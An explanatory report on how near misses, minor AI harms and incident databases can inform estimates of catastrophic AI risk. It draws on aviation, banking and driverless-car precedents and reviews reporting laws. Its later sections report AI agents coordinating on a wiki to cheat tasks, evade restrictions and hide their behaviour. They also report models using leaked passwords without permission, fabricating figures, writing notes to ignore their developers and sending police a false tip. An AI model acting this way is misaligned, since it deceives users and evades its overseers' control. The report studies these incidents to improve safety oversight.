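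Adding up small probabilities across thousands of cases can produce large errors. If 20,000 minor cases each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.02. If analysts wrongly put the chance at one in 10,000, they would expect two catastrophes. Few people can tell such small probabilities apart for an unfamiliar kind of event. Companies would do better to use the minor cases to measure how often safeguards fail, and to estimate the chance of catastrophe only for the few cases that came closest to one.

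The greater danger is that a serious case gets lost among the minor ones. Suppose software discards 19,800 of the 20,000 cases, and staff check 300 of the discarded ones at random without finding anything serious. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 1% of the discarded cases, or nearly 200, could still be serious. Checking 3,000 and still finding nothing serious would reduce that to about 20. Staff should also check more of the cases in which several safeguards had already failed.

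Some cases can't wait for this kind of analysis. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule is sensible because an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, while a delay could let an agent do serious damage.

### When near misses make people bolder

Even a well-analysed near miss can teach people the wrong lesson. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of a space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed because of a problem the manager had not dealt with, and in a third the same problem arose but luck saved the mission. Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed, although the lucky and failed managers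 differed only in their luck.

In another experiment, participants were asked whether a Mars rover should keep driving through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to keep driving. Surviving a storm can be evidence that storms are less dangerous than people thought, as in the calculation with the monitoring system. But these participants had been told the probability of failure, so the earlier storms gave them no reason to think the next one was safer. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made the same probability feel less dangerous. The choices were hypothetical, so the effect may differ when the consequences are real.

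*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes a similar case at NASA. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. Engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight in 1981. They studied the problem, concluded that there was enough margin for safety, and kept flying. As more shuttles returned safely with damaged rings, the damage came to seem normal, which Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". In January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

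In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules and based each decision on earlier ones that had seemed reasonable. She doesn't think managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Such a problem is harder to prevent, because a company can't solve it just by looking for people who break the rules.

The engineers' evidence would also have been clearer if they had counted the flights without damage. The night before the launch, some argued that the cold would make the rings less effective. Others looked only at the flights with damage and saw no clear link with temperature, since damage had occurred in warm weather too. The official inquiry later included every flight and found damage on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. An AI company that records only its near misses could overlook a similar pattern, such as agents misbehaving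 far more often on tasks they can't complete.

AI companies may be especially prone to this problem because their agents do so much work without causing harm. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that severe failures may be too rare to correct people's growing trust in AI. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July 2026 looks similar to NASA's decisions to keep flying, but NASA's managers knew about the damaged rings and had accepted them, whereas the leaders of OpenAI's response apparently didn't know about the message board.

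People can also forget the lesson. The National Academy of Engineering's *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (2004) describes the nuclear industry as repeatedly learning, forgetting and relearning how to respond to precursors.

How people describe a near miss may influence what others learn from it. In later experiments on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss that seemed to show they were resilient, and more after one that emphasised how easily things could have gone wrong. A company could begin its report on the September event with the failure of the automatic stop instead of the engineers' success in ending the run. It could also give some reviewers an account that ends when the stop failed and ask them how likely serious harm was. If their estimates were much higher than those of reviewers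 who knew the outcome, knowing that no harm occurred may have lowered the second group's estimates.

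## What minor harms say about major ones

AI systems also cause many actual harms on a small scale, such as a $13,000 scam using a cloned voice or a coding agent mistakenly deleting a company database. Several public records collect news reports of these harms. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe wants to know how often small harms happen and whether their frequency gives any indication of losses thousands of times larger.

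### The public records

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that the researcher Sean McGregor began in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls wanting AI companies to learn from past failures as airlines do. Anyone can submit a news report of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors review the report and group all coverage of the same event under one number. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and the database's *Large language model developers* page has since listed Incident 1783.

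The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger, automated record. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies articles about AI, and language models sort about 1,000 events a day. The models keep "incidents", in which AI led to actual harm, and "hazards", in which it could plausibly have done so. They also write the summaries and merge entries that seem to describe the same event. In November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

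Part of the difference comes from the broad definition of a hazard. The hazards listed for 12 November included a new Israeli cruise missile, a $30 million investment in a German drone software company, and a speech about jobs by a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Two other entries that day both concerned suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korea's tax accountant exam. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and its methodology page gives the number of new entries as about ten a day in one place and 30 in another. An estimator counting harms would first have to remove the hazards and duplicates.

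The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of the reported incidents.

The tracker's team has begun to check how well this sorting works. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers first worked separately, then agreed on a final answer. Their separate severity ratings scored only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models matched the final ratings at least that well, and the team concluded that the models were about as accurate as people.

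That is a low standard for severity, which is what an estimator most needs to know when asking whether large harms are becoming more common. The language models did much worse at assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less often than expected by chance. New instructions brought the best model up to the human standard, but the team had developed them on the same ten incidents it used to test them. It plans a larger study in which it will hold back some incidents for testing.

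### What the news leaves out

Reported AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media attention. Journalists cover only some of the harms, and people submit only some of those stories to the database. Fraud victims may keep quiet, and voice-cloning scams stop being news once they are common. Harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of privacy, may never produce an event for a journalist to report.

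The reports also omit much of what a risk modeller needs. In more than a third of the incidents since 2023, the AI developer is unknown, often because a story about a scam names the social network where the scam appeared but not the tool that made the fake video. Richards and colleagues found that developers and the companies using their systems rarely fill the gaps. Since the database began to record official responses, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

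Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 109 new entries from February to April, and his next roundup lists 148 from May to July. That is 36% more, but many of the entries describe events from earlier years. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people, because reports of fake election videos led Atherton to search the local press for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

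Statisticians can correct for reporting delays if the delays are regular. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) proposes "nowcasting", which epidemiologists use to estimate the current number of cases from late and incomplete reports. If editors usually find 40% of a quarter's incidents by the end of that quarter, and they have found 60 by the end of this one, the eventual total should be about 150. The correction fails when editors change where they look, as they did with Kosovo.

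It is also unclear whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem. The AI Incident Database has one entry for more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automatic moderation reportedly banned by mistake, and one for the $13,000 voice scam. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many people were harmed or how much they lost.

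### Why a count needs exposure

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming safer without a measure of how much it was used. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents in 10 million hours of work one year, and 200 in 40 million hours the next. Incidents have doubled, but use has quadrupled, so the rate has halved from 10 to 5 per million hours. The rate is useful to a customer deciding whether to give an agent an hour's work, but a government estimating national damage needs the total.

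The public records have no such measure of use, and the OECD instead compares incidents with other news about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that incidents are rising in number but have remained a stable share of all AI events in the news. This adjusts for journalists' interest in AI, which can change for reasons unrelated to use. If a stock market crash led to many more stories about AI companies, incidents would make up a smaller share of the coverage even if nobody were safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage, so the share for a theme such as privacy can fall merely because another theme gets more attention.

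A total for hours of use can also mislead if the kind of use changes. Suppose agents cause one incident per million hours when they draft emails and 20 per million when they make payments:

| | Hours on email | Hours on payments | Incidents | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9 million | 1 million | 29 | 2.9 |
| Second year | 20 million | 20 million | 420 | 10.5 |

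The overall rate more than triples, even though neither kind of work has become more dangerous. A company should therefore record exposure separately for kinds of tasks that carry different risks.

### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

The overlap between two incident databases can give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from the records, just as companies and police could use the overlap between two lists to estimate the number of criminal groups misusing a model. Suppose one database has 200 incidents from a given year, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. The first contains 20% of the second's incidents, so if it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. Together the databases contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both.

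The result is too low if both databases depend on the same news, because they will tend to share the widely covered incidents and miss any that no newspaper covers. In an extreme case, journalists might report only 1,000 of 5,000 incidents. If each database picks its entries at random from those 1,000, about 30 will appear in both. The calculation will then give about 1,000, which leaves out the 4,000 unreported incidents.

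Poor matching causes an error in the other direction, making the estimate too high. If ten more incidents are in both databases but under different descriptions, the true overlap is 40 and the estimate should be 750. The MIT tracker can't serve as a second list for the AI Incident Database because it takes its incidents from that database. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or hospital records.

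### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small harms predict large ones is familiar from workplace safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. He based the estimate on insurance files and factory records. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing cuts and bruises.

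Researchers can't check Heinrich's 300:29:1 ratio because his original records are lost. He also counted any injury that a factory reported to its insurer as "major", so many of these were far from fatal. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. These ratios depend on the industry and on what counts as an injury, so an AI company can't assume that Heinrich's applies to AI.

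Even if the ratio varies, minor accidents might still help to predict serious ones. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) found some support for this in records from more than 25,000 US mining sites, where less serious injuries helped to predict later deaths. But Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) found the opposite in Finnish construction, where deaths tended to be higher when fewer accidents were reported. In American workplaces, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses fell by more than 40% between 2003 and 2018, while the death rate fell by only about an eighth. Some of that difference may come from companies recording fewer minor injuries.

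Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared each major US airline's rate of non-fatal incidents and accidents in the early and mid-1990s with the chance that a passenger on one of its flights, chosen at random, would die. Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, slightly lower death rates. There were few airlines and few fatal crashes, so the slight negative relationship could be due to chance. Even so, the results gave passengers no reason to choose an airline by its minor incidents. Many of those incidents, such as injuries from turbulence, have little to do with what makes a plane crash.

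A company that judges its safety by its rate of minor injuries can overlook a serious danger. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had treated its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. That rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, and did not measure whether staff were maintaining the equipment that kept flammable liquids contained.

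Linda Bellamy (2015) helped explain the conflicting results by sorting more than 20,000 Dutch workplace accidents by type of hazard. The proportion that were fatal differed greatly between hazards. But within each type of hazard, the less serious accidents had much the same causes as the fatal ones and could provide information about them. Heinrich specified in later editions of his book that his ratio applied to accidents of the same kind.

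Minor harms can help to predict major ones when both have the same causes. In an invented example, an AI agent's typing errors cause 1,000 small payment losses and one large loss, while stolen passwords cause ten small losses and two large ones. If the company halves the typing errors, small losses fall by about half, from 1,010 to 510, but large losses fall by only a sixth, from 3 to 2.5. The company would learn more about large losses from the ten small losses that involved stolen passwords than from the 1,000 caused by typing errors.

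Some AI harms seem to meet this condition. The OECD's monitor describes a North Korean scheme that used fake video calls to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency from many victims. The $13,000 voice scam also relied on imitating a real person, so better ways to confirm a caller's identity could help prevent both. Coding agents that delete one user's photos may have the same faults as agents that delete a company's main database. A modeller can learn very little about biological attacks from small scams, though, because an attacker needs different skills and materials and has to get past different safeguards.

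### From $10,000 losses to $1 billion losses

When small and large losses have the same causes, a modeller can try to calculate the frequency of large losses from that of small ones. Many kinds of loss roughly follow a power law, in which the number of losses above a given size falls by the same proportion each time that size rises tenfold. If N₀ losses a year exceed the amount x₀, the number that exceed a larger amount x is N₀ × (x ÷ x₀)^−α. The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, a tenth as many losses exceed $100,000 as exceed $10,000. The fraction is about a fifth if α is 0.7 and about a twentieth if α is 1.3.

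Suppose 1,000 losses a year exceed $10,000. A billion dollars is 100,000 times as much, so the small differences in the exponent have a very large effect:

| Exponent | Losses a year above $1 million | Losses a year above $1 billion | Average time between losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.3 | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.0003 | 3,200 years |

The estimates differ by a factor of 16 at $1 million and by a factor of 1,000 at $1 billion. A modeller who thinks the three exponents are equally likely should average the three estimates rather than use the middle one. The average is about 0.11 losses a year above $1 billion, and 97% of it comes from the exponent of 0.7.

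A large record can reduce this uncertainty. With 1,000 losses and a true exponent of 1, the usual estimate would have a 95% range of about 0.94 to 1.06, which corresponds to between 0.005 and 0.02 billion-dollar losses a year. With only 50 losses, the range would be about 0.72 to 1.28, almost as wide as the one in the table.

That precision depends on the power law continuing beyond the data. In a typical year with an exponent of 1, the largest of the 1,000 losses would be around $10 million, so the modeller would have no direct evidence about losses a hundred times larger. Researchers have disagreed about whether the sizes of data breaches follow a power law. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010) found that the number of identities stolen per breach did, with an exponent of about 0.7. Benjamin Edwards and colleagues (2016) fitted breach sizes with a log-normal distribution, in which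 extremely large breaches are much rarer. The two curves can look similar over the range of recorded breaches but imply very different probabilities of a breach larger than any so far.

Gaps in the record can distort the exponent too, and missing small harms can make a catastrophe look more likely. Suppose the true exponent is 1, so that 900 of the 1,000 losses are between $10,000 and $100,000 and 100 are larger. If journalists report all the larger losses but only half of the smaller ones, the record will contain 450 smaller losses and 100 larger ones. A modeller who uses these numbers will get an exponent of 0.74 and expect 0.11 billion-dollar losses a year, about 11 times the correct figure. The modeller could avoid this error by using only losses above $100,000, where the record is complete, but would then have only 100 losses to work with, instead of the 1,000 in a complete record.

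### How banks tried to do it

Banks attempted this kind of extrapolation on a large scale. They lose money through fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and staff mistakes, and regulators call these operational losses. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank could use its own statistical model to decide how much capital to hold against them, if its regulator approved the model. The capital had to be enough to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability, so that losses would exceed it in only one year in 1,000.

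A bank normally needed at least five years of its own loss records. It also had to use data on losses at other banks, specialists' judgements about possible disasters, and information about its own controls. Banks commonly estimated the yearly number and the size of losses of each type, then simulated thousands of years. The rules divided losses into seven types across eight lines of business, giving 56 combinations, and a bank might have very few large losses in any one of them.

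The example with 1,000 losses a year shows how difficult this was. The loss that a bank should expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years is about $400 million with an exponent of 1.3, $10 billion with 1.0, and $3.7 trillion with 0.7. The last figure is more than the total assets of most of the world's largest banks. Modellers could limit the more absurd results, but only by making assumptions that they could not test with their data.

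The largest losses may also have different causes from common ones. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion closing unauthorised trades made by one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. A bank could record thousands of card frauds without learning how much a trader could lose by hiding his positions from his managers.

In December 2017 the Basel Committee decided to abolish the approach. It considered the models too complex, and banks' methods differed so much that regulators could not compare the results. The replacement is a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and, unless national regulators choose otherwise, its average losses over the past ten years. The EU and Britain chose to leave past losses out. The formula is crude, but a bank can't lower its capital requirement by choosing a different curve.

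AI modellers have worse records than the banks had, so they have even less reason to set a limit on catastrophic risk by extrapolating from small losses. Loss records can still be useful for shorter extrapolations. If an exponent is uncertain by 0.3 in either direction, an estimate for losses ten times as large is uncertain by a factor of 2. The factor is 4 for losses 100 times as large and about 32 for losses 100,000 times as large. A company with good records of $10,000 losses could make a useful estimate for $1 million losses, and use a risk model with separate steps for anything much larger.

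### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best safety data of any AI system, because they have a clear unit of exposure, the mile, and human drivers provide a baseline. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. US road crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, driverless cars would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so they would need to drive at least that far without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers.

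| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show that the cars are no worse | Miles needed to show that they are 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can measure the injury rate with far less driving. But a fall in injuries implies a proportional fall in deaths only if the ratio of injuries to deaths stays the same. Driverless cars may change that ratio, for instance by avoiding high-speed crashes but being hit from behind more often at low speed.

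Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. It relaxed the rules in 2025, for example by no longer requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. The published reports do not include the miles each company drove, so readers can't compare companies' crash rates from the reports alone. The AI Incident Database has the same limitation. At least six of its new entries from May to July 2026 concern Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, and two concern its rival Zoox, but Waymo's cars drive many more miles.

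Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. By June 2025 its cars had driven 96 million miles without a person at the wheel. Waymo reported 80% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 91% fewer with a serious injury or death. An earlier peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer of these serious crashes, but so few occurred that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%.

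These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same roads, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about one death in 96 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 35% chance of causing none over that distance.

Critics also point out that Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although outsiders can check the crashes against the reports to NHTSA. The comparison depends on an estimate of how many human crashes the police never hear about. If police record 2.7 injury crashes per million miles and miss 32% of them, the true rate is about 4. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage would look smaller. The figures also come mainly from city streets in places with mild weather, so they may not apply to motorways or snow. They combine several versions of the software, so an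 average could hide a fault in the newest one.

Injury rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Recent entries in the AI Incident Database describe Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed construction zones on motorways, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and drove into a flooded road. None of these reports includes a rate, but each describes a situation that engineers can test.

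A company's record of minor crashes may not cover the cause of the next serious one. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers would have had. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is the right response to most minor crashes, so a low rate of such crashes did not reveal this danger.

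AI agents lack two advantages that driverless cars have, a good unit of exposure and a human rate for comparison. An hour of an agent's work can involve anything from correcting spelling to moving money, so it is a poorer unit than a mile. OpenAI's simulation of coding work did count tasks, but readers would also need to know how often human programmers do comparable things, such as deleting stored data without asking, to judge whether GPT-6 Astra's rate of serious flags was low.

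## Getting incidents reported

An estimator can use a near miss or a minor harm only if somebody reports it. Reporting can bring legal fees, bad press and delays for the reporter, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an AI company discovers that its agents can get past a network filter that ten other companies also use, and it repairs its own copy. Warning the others would save them $1 million each but cost the company $3 million in lawyers and lost customers (all figures invented). The eleven companies together would be $7 million better off, but the company giving the warning would bear the whole cost, so it has a good reason to keep quiet.

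Airlines had a similar problem. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for landing at Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

Outsiders have been the first to publicise some AI incidents. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' intrusions only after third parties had reported them. One of these intrusions was into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

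### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries collect reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding somebody accountable for harm |
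| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or outsiders may report to a company, a regulator or another body |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the danger has developed | A flaw, a situation in which the flaw could do harm, a near miss, or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows | Sharing information, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

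Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability largely determines whether reporting is mandatory and who runs the system. People won't report a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it, so few systems manage both. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies with no power to punish tend to run those meant for learning. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about incidents that make its own work look bad.

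Which incidents a reporting system collects depends on who reports to it. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will probably complain to the company that sold the agent, which may have bought the underlying model from someone else. If a reporting law applies only to model developers, that complaint will go unreported unless the seller passes it on.

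Aviation and pesticide regulators run many reporting channels because knowledge of incidents is scattered. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of worker. The US Coast Guard instead runs a single contact point for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each report to the right agency. A single contact point is easier for someone who doesn't know whether to report a misbehaving AI agent to the police, a cybersecurity agency or an AI regulator.

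For risk estimates, the most important choice is how far a danger must develop before anyone has to report it. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of these reports.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

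The best-known system for collecting reports of near misses grew out of the crash near Dulles. The FAA began to collect confidential reports in 1975, but crews feared it would punish them, so NASA took over the following year. NASA has expertise in aviation and no power to fine pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and other aviation workers can send it reports.

Suppose a pilot has permission to climb to 10,000 feet but climbs to 11,000 by mistake, then notices and descends before meeting another aircraft. The pilot describes the event on a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details. Analysts at NASA's reporting office, who have long experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the form. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a misleading airport chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. They may also phone the pilot to ask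 what caused the mistake.

NASA then stamps the strip with the date and mails it back to the pilot, keeping no copy. The analysts remove the names of people and airlines from the report and replace the exact date with a month, so researchers can't find out who reported the incident. They also combine reports that describe the same event. Many of the reports go into a public database, which researchers can search for a particular hazard, and NASA publishes instructive ones in a monthly newsletter.

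The strip gives the pilot a reason to report. The FAA promises not to use the report itself as evidence for a penalty. If it learns of the mistake another way, the pilot can show the strip and avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA can still record a violation. This protection applies only if the pilot reported within ten days, made the mistake by accident and has had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The arrangement doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

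NASA has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute this success to the removal of names, the limits on punishment, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. NASA's involvement alone doesn't make such a system work. Wei and Heim also describe a NASA programme for American railways, modelled on this one, that went badly. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

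### Why the counts are not rates

The aviation reports show what can go wrong, but not how often. Suppose pilots make 10,000 altitude mistakes in each of two years. In the first year, they report 10% of them. In the second, the FAA installs equipment that detects such mistakes, so more pilots want the protection of the strip, and they report 20%. The number of reports doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, although the number of mistakes hasn't changed.

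The protection also affects which mistakes people report. A pilot who has broken a rule has more to gain from the strip than one who only had a frightening experience, so broken rules probably make up too large a share of the database. NASA also doesn't count the flights on which nothing happened. An analyst who has removed duplicates can conclude from 1,000 reports of a mistake that it happened at least about 1,000 times.

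A count of reported incidents is much more useful when somebody has measured how complete it is. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that FAA systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. If the FAA received 9,100 reports in a year, the true number of collisions would be about 10,000, and dividing that by the number of flights would give the collision rate. An AI regulator could measure completeness by checking what share of the incidents in a random sample of a company's activity logs the company had reported.

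### What the laws require

Four sets of rules adopted by December 2026 either require developers of advanced AI to report incidents or explain how they should report them. The table leaves out sector rules such as those for driverless cars.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Near misses | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Not covered | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for infrastructure | National regulators | None required |
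| EU Code of Practice | One of the most capable general-purpose models leads to similar harm, or suffers a serious security breach such as theft of the model | Only as background to a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | None required |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Only some cases of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
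| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | As in California | 72 hours | A new state office for AI, DIGIT | Yearly reports by the office |

Two of these are not yet fully in effect. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as AI that helps select job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an Illinois law with similar duties takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits.

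Most of the triggers require serious harm, so the laws would miss most of the events needed for precursor analysis. For example, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with other companies.

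California's clause on deception is the main exception, because it can apply even when a model hasn't hurt anyone. However, the deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The developer is the first to judge whether the increase is material, and a company that rates its overall risk as very low will seldom conclude that one deceptive model has raised it much.

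The deadlines are also less strict than they look, because they run from when the company discovers the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises corporate lawyers to define "discover" themselves, since the law doesn't. In July 2026, during testing, one of Anthropic's models sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In such a case, a company could meet a 15-day deadline and still report more than two months after the event.

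### The wiki and OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI adopted a broader policy of its own after outsiders found an incident that it had kept quiet. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity and found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries a Reuters report, says that agents had been using the site as a message board since May to share ways of cheating on tasks, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their behaviour. About half of the agents signed with names suggesting a connection to OpenAI.

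Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. They also said that some investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The company later said, according to CNA, that it had not disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Estimating frequency requires knowing about repeat cases as well as the first, so resemblance to earlier reports is a bad reason to leave a case out, though it may be a reasonable test of what is newsworthy.

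OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. It published a framework on 16 September, along with reports on six earlier cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how OpenAI will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in ways nobody intended. The Standard (2026) reports that an incident can qualify even if it harmed no one and isn't part of a pattern, and that it can happen at any stage from development to public use. Unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems all count.

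*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's procedure for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks. The company publishes a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that involve other organisations, take longer, although the company may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating. If the teams decide against disclosure, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders.

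None of the six cases had significant consequences, so probably none would have met the threshold for a report under the harm clauses in the table. In one, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to data services and used them without permission to look for a company's earnings. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. In another, a model that needed a source for its answer uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. In a third, an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 such notes.

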